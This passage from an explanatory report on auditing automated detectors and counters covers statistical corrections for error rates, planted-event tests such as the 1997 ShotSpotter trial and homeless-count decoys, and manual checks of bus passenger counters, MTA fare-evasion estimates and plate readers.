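|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11.4% | 1,139 |
| 97% | 9.1% | 909 |
| 95% | 6.7% | 667 |
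| 88% | Below zero | None |

All four specificities might look good, but a city with more scaffolding, more shadows or older images could easily have a false alarm rate a few points higher than the test city, which is enough to change the corrected total. The problem is worse for rare events. If Rafe and Das had applied the correction to all five million crash accounts, a specificity of 99.9 percent would have meant about 5,000 false positives, nearly as many as the real cases. They applied it only to the accounts that the keyword search had flagged, most of which did describe a pregnancy.

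Researchers often run into the correction's limits. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a language model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model's specificity on a test set was 96.8 percent, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the raw rate was below 3.2 percent. They also had to assume that the error rates from 164 test pairs held for all 65,704 pairs.

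*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic checker that flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with transaction software, although people confirmed 23 defects in it. No correction can recover those defects from a raw rate of zero. For other batches, the only available detection rate was for types of defect, while the raw rate was for individual conversation turns, so the paper presents its corrected figures as order-of-magnitude illustrations. A city would create the same mismatch if it applied a detection rate per violation to sites, because some sites have several violations.

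The correction also depends on who supplied the ground truth. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, found that software had labeled 23.3 percent of posts as educational. Correcting against the study's agreed labels gave 19.5 percent, while using one annotator's labels gave 12.7 percent and using the other's gave 24.0 percent. Similarly, more visits will not resolve a disagreement between two inspectors about what counts as a violation.

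### Estimating areas from maps

The same two-sample method works for a map made from satellite images, except that analysts estimate areas instead of counting sites. Adding up the pixels that the map shows as deforested usually gives the wrong area, because the map shows some intact forest as cleared and some cleared forest as intact, and these errors rarely cancel out. Olofsson and colleagues (2014) recommend using the map to divide the land into groups, then estimating the deforested area from a random sample of carefully checked pixels in every group.

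In a hypothetical example, a map of 10 million pixels shows 200,000 as deforested. Analysts check about 640 pixels, 75 of them in the area mapped as deforested. Of those 75, 88 percent really are deforested, so the analysts estimate that about 176,000 of the 200,000 mapped pixels are too. From the checks elsewhere, they estimate that the map missed about 59,000 more. The estimated total is 235,000 pixels, plus or minus 68,000. The map's total is inside that range but has no margin of error attached.

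Mapmakers call precision measured by area "user's accuracy" and the detection rate measured by area "producer's accuracy." In the example, user's accuracy is 88 percent, give or take 7 points, and producer's accuracy is 75 percent, give or take 21 points. The second margin is wide, again because only a small number of misses were found in a very large area.

The method assumes that the checked labels are more accurate than the map. These labels may come from field visits, sharper images, or several analysts examining the same images more closely than the software does. Olofsson and colleagues warn that even small errors in the checked labels can seriously bias the results. They also want the checked pixels kept separate from those used to train the software, since it usually does better on examples it was trained on.

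A map can also be accurate overall but poor in one region, so Tyukavina and colleagues advise users of a global map to run their own check for the region they care about. Similarly, a citywide detection rate of 80 percent doesn't show that a camera system works equally well in every neighborhood. To find out, a city needs enough checks in each neighborhood.

### Prediction-powered inference

Flagged and unflagged groups suit yes-or-no records, but many systems produce numbers. Suppose automatic counters record an average of 31.4 passengers per trip on 10,000 bus trips. Staff count the passengers on 200 random trips and find that the counters overcount by an average of 1.2, so the corrected average is 30.2.

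Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this idea. For an average, their method has two steps:

1. Average the software's predictions over all the cases.
2. Subtract the average error (prediction minus truth) in the sample that people have checked.

The average error is called the rectifier. Correcting for it gives a smaller margin of error than using the checked sample alone when the errors vary less than the quantity itself. Suppose passenger loads typically vary by 20 from trip to trip, but the counter's errors vary by only 3. With 200 staff counts alone, the margin is about 2.8 passengers. Using the same 200 counts to correct the counters reduces it to about 0.4.

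For averages, this is a difference estimator, which survey statisticians have used for decades, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. Their method extends it to medians, other percentiles and regression coefficients, without assuming anything about how the software works or how accurate it is. If the predictions are poor, the interval is wider but still valid.

The basic version of the method requires the checked and unchecked cases to come from the same population, so staff can't do all their counts on quiet routes. The software must also have been developed without the checked cases. If a vendor uses the 200 staff counts to tune its counters and then measures the error on the same trips, the error will look too small.

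With yes-or-no flags, the method has less to offer. Suppose the inspectors had chosen 500 building sites at random from all 10,000 without looking at the flags, and the results had matched the true proportions: 15 false alarms and 9 misses. The software overcounts by (15 − 9) / 500, or 1.2 percentage points. Subtracting this from the raw rate of 10 percent gives 8.8 percent, or 880 violations once more. The margins differ:

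| How the city uses 500 visits | Estimated violations | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random sites, ignoring the flags | 880 | ±249 |
| Random sites, prediction-powered | 880 | ±192 |
| Random sites, prediction-powered and tuned | 880 | ±172 |
| 200 flagged and 300 unflagged sites | 880 | ±156 |

The tuned version multiplies the predictions by a factor, lambda, in both steps. Setting lambda to 0 leaves out the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed lambda and, with a good choice of lambda, is at least as precise as using the checked cases alone. The best value in this example is about 0.68. Separate samples still do better here because they put more of the visits where the flags are most often wrong.

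Several recent papers extend the method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* uses it to evaluate language software with fewer human ratings. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers how many cases to check and comes with free software. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites versions for stratified samples, samples in which some cases are more likely to be selected, and checks done in several waves. These versions matter to agencies, which have good reason to check flagged cases more heavily than the basic method allows. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) proposes a version for software that provides more than a single best guess for each case.

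### Visits that repeat each other

All the margins so far assume that each visit provides independent information. Inspectors save travel time by visiting ten neighboring sites in a morning, but those sites may have the same builder, and the software may have judged them from the same blurry image. Likewise, sixty cars that pass one camera in an hour are all recorded from the same angle, with the same clock and in the same evening glare.

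Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if cases in the same cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. For clusters of m cases, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

Suppose the 300 unflagged visits were to 30 clusters of ten sites, with a correlation of 0.1 within clusters. They would provide about as much information as 158 independent visits (300 / 1.9). The interval for the total would widen from 724–1,036 to about 673–1,087. If the inspectors had found no violations, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 171 misses instead of 90.

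Real clusters can be much worse. Olofsson and colleagues cite a study of land cover in Europe in which examining an entire 10-by-10-kilometer square gave no more information than checking 25 random points. They recommend clusters only if the savings are large or the purpose of the check requires them. An agency should therefore prefer ten minutes at each of thirty cameras to five hours at one, if it can afford the travel.

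Staff who use clusters can calculate a realistic confidence interval by resampling whole clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this with 82 scientific papers. It drew 82 papers at random from that set, allowing repeats, kept all the comment pairs from each one, recalculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times. A transit agency could do the same with bus trips, keeping all the stops on a trip together.

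### How often to repeat a check

A check describes the system as it was during the period sampled. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend a new accuracy assessment for each new version of a map, and the same reasoning applies to new software, cameras or thresholds. But agencies don't always know when a vendor has changed something, and the world can change as well, so they also need to repeat checks on a regular schedule.

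Small annual checks detect only large changes. If the share of unflagged building sites with violations doubled from 2 to 4 percent, inspectors would expect to find violations on 12 of 300 visits instead of 6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven. Spreading the 300 visits over the year, at about six a week, covers different seasons and breaks up clusters, though it doesn't add information about the yearly average. It also provides some checks from before and after any change discovered later.

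Combining several years gives a steadier estimate if the error rate has stayed the same. Rafe and Das combined nine years of checks on their keyword search after finding no sign, in a statistical test, that its miss rate differed between years. But with only about five positives from the model each year, the test was unlikely to detect anything but a large change.

Error rates measured on old software can't be used to correct totals after a switch to different software. *Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models that could help cities monitor public attitudes toward homeless people. It compared the models' labels with human labels on 1,698 posts, news items and council comments from ten US cities. All six models overstated "not in my backyard" opposition, GPT-4.1 by 4.0 percentage points and Qwen 2.5 by 27.4. A city that switched from GPT-4.1 to Qwen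 would see apparent opposition rise by about 23 points in the same set of texts.

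## Tests with planted events

A random sample of unflagged cars almost never includes a wanted one. A police department can instead supply the wanted cars itself. It could put 30 of its own unmarked cars on a test hot list, drive them past its cameras and count the alerts. If 24 cars set off an alert, the cameras missed six, and the department knows which cars they were, where they were missed and in what light.

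### Test shots in Redwood City

Researchers tested a gunshot detector this way in June 1997. ShotSpotter, then a product of Trilon Technology, picks up gunfire through microphones and locates it by comparing when the sound reaches each one. Eight rooftop sensors covered about a square mile of Redwood City, California, where residents often complained of people firing guns into the air.

Mazerolle, Frank and colleagues (1999), in *A Field Evaluation of the ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System*, chose 32 places at random. Residents had reported gunfire in the previous year at 22 of them and none at the other 10. The researchers also assigned the weapon and the number of blank rounds at random. One researcher went to each place with a police officer, who fired the shots, while another sat in the dispatch center with a Trilon technician. Except at the first event, neither the dispatchers nor the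 technician knew in advance where or when the shots would come. Reporters attended the first event and Trilon knew about it, so the researchers left it out and scored the other 31.

| Weapon | Test events | Detected | Located automatically | Located after a technician's adjustment | Not located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shotgun | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Pistol | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Assault rifle | 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
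| Total | 31 | 24 | 14 | 12 | 5 |

The system therefore detected 77 percent of the events. The researchers' event-by-event list and the journal version, *Technological approaches to controlling random gunfire* (Watkins, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2002), both show 25 detections, which would make the rate 81 percent. The difference hardly matters with so few events, since even with 25 detections the 95 percent interval runs from about 64 to 91 percent. The researchers had asked for 120 events and the police had offered 20. With 120, the margin of error would have been about 7 percentage points instead of 14.

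The system located 84 percent of the events, with a median error of 25 feet, but it located only 45 percent without help. For the rest of the located events, the technician changed the software's settings after the shots and ran the calculation again. A dispatcher would not normally have a technician there to do this. The average error was 26.5 feet for the automatic locations and 59 feet for the adjusted ones, three of which were wrong by more than 150 feet.

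Mazerolle and colleagues report several other compromises that helped the system. They fired only from 10 a.m. to 3 p.m. and from 7 to 10 p.m., to avoid rush-hour noise. Partway through, they replaced the assault rifle with a pistol or shotgun at five locations, because the system was least likely to detect the rifle and the test included so few events. But they had originally planned more rifle shots because they had heard that people in Redwood City fired that weapon most. If they had used the rifle for those five events and the system had located them at the same rate as the other eight rifle events, it would have located about 11 of the 31 events on its own instead of 14.

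On the second morning one of the sensors stopped working. Shots at three places set off no automatic alert, so the researchers fired there again and postponed other tests until the sensor was working. They thought the results would probably have been the same with seven sensors, but the missed shots suggest otherwise. Trilon could not supply records of how often its sensors were down. The trial therefore measured how well the system detected shots when it was working, but not how often it was working, which a city also needs to know.

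The blanks used in the test were harder for the system to detect than live rounds, because they produce a weaker sound wave. *Random Gunfire Problems and Gunshot Detection Systems* (Mazerolle, Watkins and colleagues, 1999), a summary for the National Institute of Justice, therefore concluded that the system should detect significantly more than 80 percent of real gunfire. That seems too confident, because the officer fired every test shot from a sidewalk. Police in Dallas told the researchers that much of the random gunfire there came from people drinking in their homes and backyards, where a building may block the sound. The blanks and the sidewalk locations bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody measured by how much.

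By one of the researchers' counts, the system missed 4 of 10 events in places where residents hadn't reported gunfire and 2 of 21 where they had. Alerts alone could not have shown this difference. The evidence is suggestive at best, because chance would produce a gap that wide in that direction about one time in fifteen. The researchers attribute it to buildings, which block more sound in some places than in others. If they are right, residents and microphones may miss the same shots, and emergency calls would be a less independent check on a gunshot detector than they seem.

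### Detectors without a planted test

Police in Dallas tried a different detector, SECURES, for two months in 1996. Its maker, Alliant Techsystems, said that it correctly identified 88 percent of shots when no nearby building blocked their path to the microphone, based on tests at military proving grounds and police ranges. Mazerolle and colleagues could not get permission to fire test shots in Dallas, so they used this figure without being able to check it. They took 151 alerts that had sent out a patrol car, added 12 percent for missed shots to get 169, and compared this total with 39 calls from residents. They reported that residents notify the police of about 23 percent of random gunfire.

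The calculation counts every alert as a real shot. If half of the alerts had been false alarms, the result would be 46 percent. A few dozen test shots would have replaced the maker's miss rate with a local one, but they would not have shown how many alerts were false.

These trials are nearly thirty years old, and ShotSpotter works differently today. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, a reviewer screens the sounds the sensors pick up and dismisses most of them before police get an alert. A new live-fire trial would have to test the reviewers as well as the sensors.

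More recent evidence comes from real shootings. Duke Law's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024) examined a 12-month pilot in Durham, North Carolina, and found 52 known incidents in which gunfire had wounded or killed someone. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of them, a detection rate of 50 percent. System failure or human error accounted for eight of the 26 misses, and excluding those eight raises the rate to 59 percent. During the Redwood City trial, testers mostly waited for failures of this kind to end. Neither Durham rate is directly comparable with the 1997 result, because the Durham shootings were real and their times and places weren't chosen for a test. Shootings that hurt someone also aren't typical of all gunfire.

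### Cars at a known speed

Speed cameras are easier to test, because a car can pass one repeatedly without alarming anyone. If the limit is 35 mph, a tester can fit a car with a separately checked speed recorder and drive past the camera 20 times at 30 mph and 20 times at 50, using each lane by day and by night. The camera should produce 20 violation records, all from the fast passes. The tester can also compare the speed on each record with the speed measured by the car's recorder.

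Laws that allow speed cameras commonly require calibration, which compares the device's readings with a reference of known accuracy. A camera can pass and still produce false records, because a violation depends on more than speed. For example, calibration would not have revealed the fault on the English motorways, where the cameras lagged behind the electronic signs.

A test car could have revealed the fault, but only by passing the camera during the lag after a change in the speed limit. If the limit on a stretch of road changes 20 times a day and the lag lasts 10 seconds each time, the camera enforces the wrong limit for 200 seconds a day. A test drive at a random time would have about a 1 in 430 chance of encountering the fault. Testers who know how the system works can change the sign as the car approaches and so test for the fault on every run. However, planted tests can find only the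 kinds of failure that testers think to plant.

### Decoys in a street count

The same method works for records that people make. On one night a year, teams in New York City walk the streets, parks and subway stations to count the people sleeping there. To find out how many people the teams miss, researchers hid decoys among those being counted, a technique statisticians call plant-capture.

Suppose a city puts 50 decoys on the street and its teams count 400 people, decoys included. Afterwards, 40 of the decoys report that a team counted them.

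1. The teams found 40 of 50 decoys, or 80 percent.
2. They counted 400 − 40 = 360 people who really were homeless.
3. If they found homeless people at the same rate as decoys, those 360 are 80 percent of the total, so the total is 360 / 0.80 = 450.

The estimate is Y / p − M, where Y is the total number of people counted, M is the number of decoys, and p is the share of decoys found. Here that is 400 / 0.80 − 50, which is again 450. With only 50 decoys, p could plausibly be from 67 to 89 percent, so the total could be from about 405 to 540.

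A decoy doesn't always know whether a team counted them, because a counter may note somebody from across the street. In the 1990 census count of homeless people, decoys could answer "yes," "maybe" or "no." Suppose the 50 decoys had instead given 32 yeses, 10 maybes and 8 noes. Treating every maybe as counted gives an estimate of 426 people, while treating none as counted gives 575. Wang, Lysy and Béliveau (2024), in *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures*, assume that the unsure decoys were counted as often as the sure ones. This puts p at 32 / 40 and the estimate back at 450. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption from the data.

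The method also assumes that a decoy is as easy to find as a homeless person. This can fail even if the decoys are convincing, because some places are harder to search than others. Suppose 40 of the decoys were at easy sites, where teams found 36, and 10 were at hard sites, where teams found 4. Suppose also that half of the 360 homeless people counted were at each kind of site. Estimating each kind of site separately gives 180 / 0.9 + 180 / 0.4, or 650 people instead of 450. Wang and colleagues extend their model to handle this, but the extended model needs enough decoys at the hard sites, and ten is very few.

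In March 2005, New York placed about 120 decoys in 59 pairs at randomly chosen sites that its teams planned to visit while counting homeless people. The teams missed 18 pairs, or 31 percent, according to a counting guide from HUD, the US housing department. *Estimating numbers of unsheltered homeless people through plant-capture and postcount survey methods* (Hopper, Shinn and colleagues, 2008) reports misses at 17 sites, or 29 percent. Because both decoys in a pair stood in the same place, the test provides only 59 independent results, and the margin of error is wide, from about 20 to 43 percent missed.

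Some teams never came, and others came but did not approach the decoys, including one that mistook them for undercover police. Counters were supposed to interview everyone awake in the area, but in crowded places they seemed to judge by appearance who was homeless.

The city's original estimate was 3,594 people. Dividing this by the share of pairs that the teams counted would raise it by 44 percent, but the researchers' analysis raised it by 28.8 percent. The increase could be lower than 44 percent if teams missed decoys mostly at sites where few homeless people sleep, because those misses then represent fewer people. Correcting only for the sites that no team visited raised the estimate by 15 percent. The city added 801 people, which is roughly halfway between the 15 and 28.8 percent increases.

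The halfway figure is a compromise with no statistical basis. The case for the lower figure is that a team might pass over a decoy who looks too well fed but stop for someone who really sleeps outside. But a team that ignores people who don't look homeless will also miss some homeless people.

Decoys stood only where teams were supposed to look, so they could not show how many people slept elsewhere. Hopper and colleagues therefore surveyed people at soup kitchens and similar services after the count. Of 293 who had not slept in a shelter, 31 to 41 percent had been somewhere counters could not have seen them. If these people were typical, and teams counted about 71 percent of visible people, the original count found fewer than half of the people sleeping outside shelters.

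Decoys are also too few to show which groups the counters miss. *Does demography have a role in measuring homelessness?* points out that the method gives no demographic breakdown.

The city still runs the count. NYC DSS's *Homeless Outreach Population Estimate 2026 Results* (2026) estimates that 4,991 people were sleeping in public places on March 10, up 11 percent from 2025. The number in the subway fell by 39 percent while the number above ground rose by 64 percent, which the city attributes to a much warmer night. The presentation reports no decoy results. Decoys in both years could have helped show how much of the change came from people moving above ground and how much came from teams finding a larger share of the people there.

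### False alarms

Tests with planted shots, cars and people measure how often a system misses an event. A gunshot detector's false alarms come mostly from ordinary noise, which testers don't control. The researchers in Redwood City also wanted to set off firecrackers, but a local ban on fireworks prevented it, so they could not measure the false alarm rate directly.

Even if the testers had also set off firecrackers, they would have learned only how often the system mistakes one for a gunshot. Precision also depends on how many firecrackers people set off, which no planted test can show. Agencies therefore have to learn about precision from ordinary alerts, for instance by sending officers to look for shell casings.

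Because of this gap, a system can easily pass a planted test for the wrong reason. The Redwood City dispatch commander wanted to lower the number of sensors that had to pick up a sound from the usual four to three for the trial, to make sure that the system registered the shots. Such a change can raise the detection rate but also let in more noise, and the trial would have recorded only the higher detection rate. An agency should therefore fix the settings before the test and keep them afterwards.

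### Surprise and safety

The technician in Redwood City knew he was at a test, although he did not know when the next shot would come. Operators who know the date of a test can repair sensors, loosen a threshold or put their best reviewer on the shift. An unannounced test spread over several weeks measures how the system normally performs, including on nights when a sensor is down.

The objections are serious, particularly for guns. Live ammunition could kill someone, which is one reason the researchers used blanks. Unexplained gunfire also frightens people, and the resulting calls can draw officers away from real emergencies. The Redwood City police warned residents and businesses beforehand. With a planted stolen car, officers who receive the alert may stop the tester at gunpoint, as they have done to innocent drivers.

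A police department can reduce these risks and still surprise the vendor. It can tell a dispatch supervisor when each test will happen, so that no armed officer responds, and tell the vendor and its reviewers only that there will be some tests this year. Warning residents makes secrecy harder, because a notice to a whole neighborhood will probably reach the vendor too. Recordings of gunfire can instead be slipped in among the sounds that reviewers hear. This endangers nobody and can be done every week, but it tests only the reviewers, because the recordings bypass the rooftop microphones.

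## Staff sent to watch and count in person

Staff who stand at a bus door or turnstile see whatever happens there, not just the events testers planted, so their counts can reveal both events the system missed and events it recorded by mistake.

### Planning a count

Suppose a transit agency wants to check the automatic passenger counters above its bus doors. It could proceed as follows:

1. Pick trips at random from the whole timetable, including Sundays and late evenings.
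2. Write down what counts as a boarding, and have two people try out the definition on the same bus.
3. Set the observers' watches to the counter's clock.
4. Have the observers count without seeing the counter's figures.
5. Compare the two counts for each trip and each stop.
6. Accept the counter, correct its totals or replace it, using limits chosen before the count.

Even a boarding needs a careful definition. Under the Federal Transit Administration's *National Transit Database 2026 Policy Manual* (2026), someone who changes buses counts twice, but someone who stays aboard while the bus changes route counts once. Employees traveling on agency business don't count. Observers also need a rule for a passenger who steps off to let others out and gets back on. Without one, two careful people can produce different totals, and the agency may mistake the difference for a counting error.

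Matching the clocks matters most when the agency compares individual stops. If twelve people board at one stop and the observer's watch is two minutes off, the comparison can show twelve missed passengers at that stop and twelve extra ones at the next, even though the counter recorded all twelve correctly.

The right fix for an error depends on how consistent the error is. If the counters record 10 percent too few passengers on every bus, the agency can divide its totals by 0.9. If one bus records 40 percent too few and the others are right, correcting the whole fleet would make the accurate counts wrong, and a technician should look at that bus.

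### Passenger counters on buses and trains

US transit agencies report their ridership to the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which may reject figures from automatic counters that it hasn't approved. To get approval, an agency has to count passengers by hand on some of the trips that the counters record. It must check at least 15 trips if it has 30 or fewer vehicles with counters. If it has more, it must check half as many trips as it has vehicles with counters, up to 50. The sample has to cover every model of counter and vehicle in the fleet and should include crowded trips. On trains, staff need to count only one car per trip.

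The agency then compares the totals:

Difference = (manual count − automatic count) / manual count

The difference must be less than 5 percent for both boardings and passenger miles, the total distance all passengers traveled. Staff can't drop a trip from the sample just because the two counts disagree. If the counters fail the test, the agency is expected to look for the cause, make repairs or adjustments, and test again. The FTA expects a test to take less than a month, which leaves time for another one before the end of the year. Every agency has to repeat the test in 2028 and every three years after that, and sooner if it installs substantially different equipment.

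A small sample can easily pass a bad counter or fail a good one. Suppose that a counter's error typically varies by 10 percentage points from trip to trip, and that all trips carry about the same number of people. These are the chances that it passes on boardings:

| Counter's true undercount | Chance of passing with 15 trips | Chance of passing with 50 trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | Over 99% |
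| 3% | 78% | 92% |
| 8% | 12% | 2% |

An agency that tested the last counter three times, on 15 trips each time, without repairing anything would have about a 32 percent chance of passing at least once. Repairs between tests are therefore as important as the 5 percent limit.

The table also assumes that staff pick trips at random, which the FTA doesn't require for this test. An agency can do all its counting in one convenient month. Agencies that estimate their annual ridership from a sample of trips face stricter rules. They have to follow a sampling plan exactly and reach a margin of error of 10 percent or less, with 95 percent confidence.

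Comparing totals can also hide errors that cancel out. If staff count 60 passengers on one trip and 20 on another, and the counter records 50 and 30, both totals are 80. But the counter missed a sixth of the passengers on the crowded bus and overcounted those on the other by half. The agency could use such a counter to report annual ridership, but not to decide which buses are too full. The passenger-mile test catches some of these errors, because a counter that records people getting off at the wrong stops will usually get the distances wrong.

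A larger gap is that the required sample includes only trips with both a valid automatic count and a valid manual count, while the FTA allows counters to produce no usable data on just under half of all trips. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 trips. Its counters work perfectly on 600 of them, which carry an average of 30 people, and fail on the other 400, which carry an average of 40. If the agency assumes 30 people on every trip, it reports 30,000 boardings instead of 34,000, an undercount of 12 percent, even though its counters passed the test with no error. The agency must tell the FTA how often its counters fail, why, and how it fills in the missing data. But to find out whether the missing trips are more crowded, it would have to send staff to count on those too.

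### Fare evasion in New York

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) has long sent staff to count people who enter the subway or board buses without paying. Until 2019 it did this badly, according to its inspector general. amNewYork reported that year that survey teams were supposed to visit 280 banks of turnstiles each quarter but on average covered only 60 percent of them, because there were few checkers and their schedules were rigid. The checkers had no manual, and those in the subway, unlike those on buses, had to wear uniforms.

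MTA officials argued that these flaws probably made the estimates of evasion too low, but the inspector general's office said that nobody could tell. The officials' argument is plausible for the uniforms, because people are less likely to jump a turnstile in front of someone who looks official. But the unvisited turnstiles could have biased the result in either direction, depending on whether they had more evasion than the others. The MTA had used the survey to estimate that it lost $215 million to evasion in 2018.

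The MTA then redesigned the survey with the inspector general's staff and Kitty Kay Chan, a data scientist at Columbia University. The new subway survey would sort stations into five groups by ridership, sample randomly within each group, and weight each group by its total number of riders, paid and unpaid, according to the Office of the MTA Inspector General's *MTA Inspector General Releases Report on Updated NYCT Fare Evasion Methodology* (2020). Suppose busy stations carry 80 percent of riders and have 10 percent evasion, while quiet ones carry 20 percent and have 25 percent evasion. A plain average of the two rates is 17.5 percent, but weighting them by ridership gives 13 percent, the actual share of riders who evade the fare.

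A panel appointed by the MTA described the survey as it operated in 2023. Each quarter, about 10 checkers made about 600 one-hour counts at randomly selected banks of turnstiles. They counted everyone who entered without paying, and the MTA took the number of paid entries from its fare system. If a checker sees 27 unpaid entries in an hour and the fare system records 173 paid ones, the evasion rate is 27 / 200, or 13.5 percent. That was also the MTA's estimate for the whole subway in the last quarter of 2022, with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. The MTA still publishes a quarterly subway rate from checkers' surveys.

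The subway has about 1,000 banks of turnstiles, so the checkers' 600 hours cover only about one hour in every 3,600. Random selection makes that enough for a citywide figure, but it comes to little more than an hour for each of the 472 stations. This makes it hard to tell whether police enforce the rules evenly. The Community Service Society's *Criminalizing Poverty* compared enforcement across neighborhoods with different racial and ethnic makeups, but measured it relative to ridership because nobody had measured actual evasion there.

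By 2023 the MTA was also trying out video software at eight banks of turnstiles in seven stations. According to Newsday, the software came from the Spanish company Awaait Artificial Intelligence and combined video with fare payment data. The MTA said it used the software to count people, not to identify them. Because the software runs all day, it can show patterns that 600 scattered hours of observation by staff can't. Evasion peaked between 3 and 4 p.m., when schools let out, and more than half of evaders walked in through emergency exit gates.

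The software put evasion at those stations at about 16 percent, and the panel thought this tended to confirm the checkers' estimate of 13.5 percent. But the checkers' figure was citywide, and evasion varies widely between stations. At seven stations where the MTA later installed new gates, the rate had ranged from 2.1 to 15.1 percent, according to the MTA's *Modern Fare Gates* (2026). The citywide figure would have been compatible with a true rate of 12 percent at the camera stations, in which case the software was overcounting by a third, or with a rate of 20 percent, in which case it was missing a fifth of evaders.

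In a proper test, checkers would count at the same eight banks of turnstiles during randomly chosen hours, without seeing the software's counts. They would need a definition of evasion that addresses a parent who pays at the turnstile and then brings a stroller in through the emergency gate, because software watching the gate might count that as evasion. The MTA could then subtract the software's average error from the software's figures, as in the example of the bus counters and the 200 staff counts, to get a usable estimate for each of those stations.

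The MTA no longer relies on checkers for its published rate of fare evasion on buses. It subtracts the number of fares paid from the number of people recorded by automatic passenger counters. If the counters record 50 people and the fare system records 35 payments, the evasion rate is 30 percent. The MTA's figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 48.2 percent. CBS News' *In pilot program, MTA checking for fare evasion* gives this as the rate on local buses, but El Diario NY's *Autobuses de NYC* (2026) gives it as the rate for all bus riders and reports 48.6 percent for local buses.

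Any error in the passenger counters affects this rate. If they record 5 percent too many people, about the most that the FTA would accept, the true rate is 45.6 percent instead of 48.2. If they record 5 percent too few, it is 50.8 percent. Each unrecorded fare also gets counted as an evasion. When Chicago's transit agency found a similar gap, it blamed its fareboxes. Someone standing by the door can often see whether a rider without a recorded fare failed to pay or the fare equipment failed to record the ride, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

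Such a check would have been useful in early 2026, when the MTA's fare evasion rate on buses rose from about 44 percent in 2025. Its chairman, Janno Lieber, partly blamed the increase on talk of making buses free, which Mayor Zohran Mamdani had promised in his campaign. But that January the fare also rose from $2.90 to $3, and the MTA stopped selling its old fare card, the MetroCard. Observers on a random sample of buses could have checked whether more people were walking past the card readers or the readers were failing to record more payments.

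The MTA's fare inspectors, called Eagle Teams, check payment in person, and in 2026 they began trying this on moving buses. They hold a device against a passenger's card or phone to see whether it has paid. One advantage over watching the door is that passengers have already decided whether to pay before they see an inspector. But the device depends on the fare system's own data, so an inspection can repeat that system's errors. The 2023 panel reported that the device didn't always detect recent payments and sometimes had trouble connecting to the bus's Wi-Fi.

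In-person surveys can also show that evasion is lower than an agency believed. San Francisco's transit agency checked 41,239 passengers on 1,141 vehicle trips in 2009 because it was worried about lost revenue. According to TransitCenter's *NYC's Fare Evasion Information Gap*, the agency found less evasion than its staff had predicted, which helped it win support for letting passengers board through every door. The survey was also large enough to compare routes, times of day and levels of crowding, which isn't possible with New York's 600 hours.

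### License plate readers

The UK's national standards for police plate readers distinguish between the share of passing plates that the camera captures and the share of captured plates that the software reads correctly. A test that used only the stored images would measure just the second.

In a hypothetical test, observers write down the license plates of 500 passing cars. The database has images of 480 of those cars, and the software read every character of the plate correctly for 456 of them.

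- Capture rate: 480 / 500 = 96%
- Correct readings among captured plates: 456 / 480 = 95%
- Correct readings among all plates: 456 / 500 = 91.2%

The last figure matters most to police looking for a car. A vendor could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy for a plate reader that misses or misreads nearly one car in eleven.

Collecting the 500 plates is difficult on a road with 1,200 cars an hour, where one passes every three seconds. Observers who write down whatever they can will favor clean plates and slow cars, which are also the easiest for the camera. Recording every tenth car avoids this and gives them 30 seconds for each plate. If the tenth car's plate is too muddy to read, they should note the car's time, lane and color so they can still check whether the camera captured it. On faster roads, recording video and reading the plates later is more practical.

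The clocks have to agree closely here as well. If a car passes every three seconds, a six-second difference between the clocks could cause each observed car to be matched to the image of a different one. Comparing the plates helps, except when the software has misread them.

Even a perfect result in such a test would not show how many alerts are wrong, because the hot list itself may be out of date.

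### Pedestrian and bicycle counters

Many cities count people on paths with sensors that send an infrared beam across the path or detect body heat. When two people walk past side by side, one can hide the other and the sensor records only one person, so the undercount grows as the path gets busier. Bicycle counters that use wire loops in the pavement can also undercount riders in a group, and they miss anyone who rides around the loop.

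The usual remedy is to send someone to count for a few hours and calculate a correction factor, which is the manual count divided by the automatic one. Here is an invented example:

| | Manual count | Automatic count | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hour | 40 | 38 | 1.05 |
| Busy hour | 300 | 240 | 1.25 |
| Both hours | 340 | 278 | 1.22 |

With the combined factor of 1.22, the city would estimate about 46 people in the quiet hour instead of 40, and 294 in the busy one instead of 300. The total for these two hours is correct only because the city calculated the factor from them. If the city applied the factor to a month of mostly quiet hours, it would overstate the number of people by up to 16 percent. It should calculate separate factors for quiet and busy periods, so its staff need to count people at quiet times as well as on pleasant Saturday afternoons.

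Using a single factor also leaves growth understated. Suppose the path becomes so popular that quiet hours turn busy, and traffic rises from 40 people an hour to 300. That is 7.5 times as many, but the sensor's count rises only from 38 to 240, or 6.3 times as many. Multiplying both counts by 1.22 doesn't change that ratio. The city would also need a new factor if it moved the sensor to a wider part of the path, where more people can walk side by side.

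### Errors made by the observers

Manual counts are not exact either, and small errors in them can decide whether a system passes. Suppose 100 people board a bus and the staff on board count 96. This is how three different passenger counters would do under the FTA's 5 percent limit if the same thing happened on every trip:

| Automatic count | True error | Difference from staff count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
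| 92 | 8% too low | 4.2% too low | Passes |
| 100 | None | 4.2% too high | Passes |
| 102 | 2% too high | 6.3% too high | Fails |

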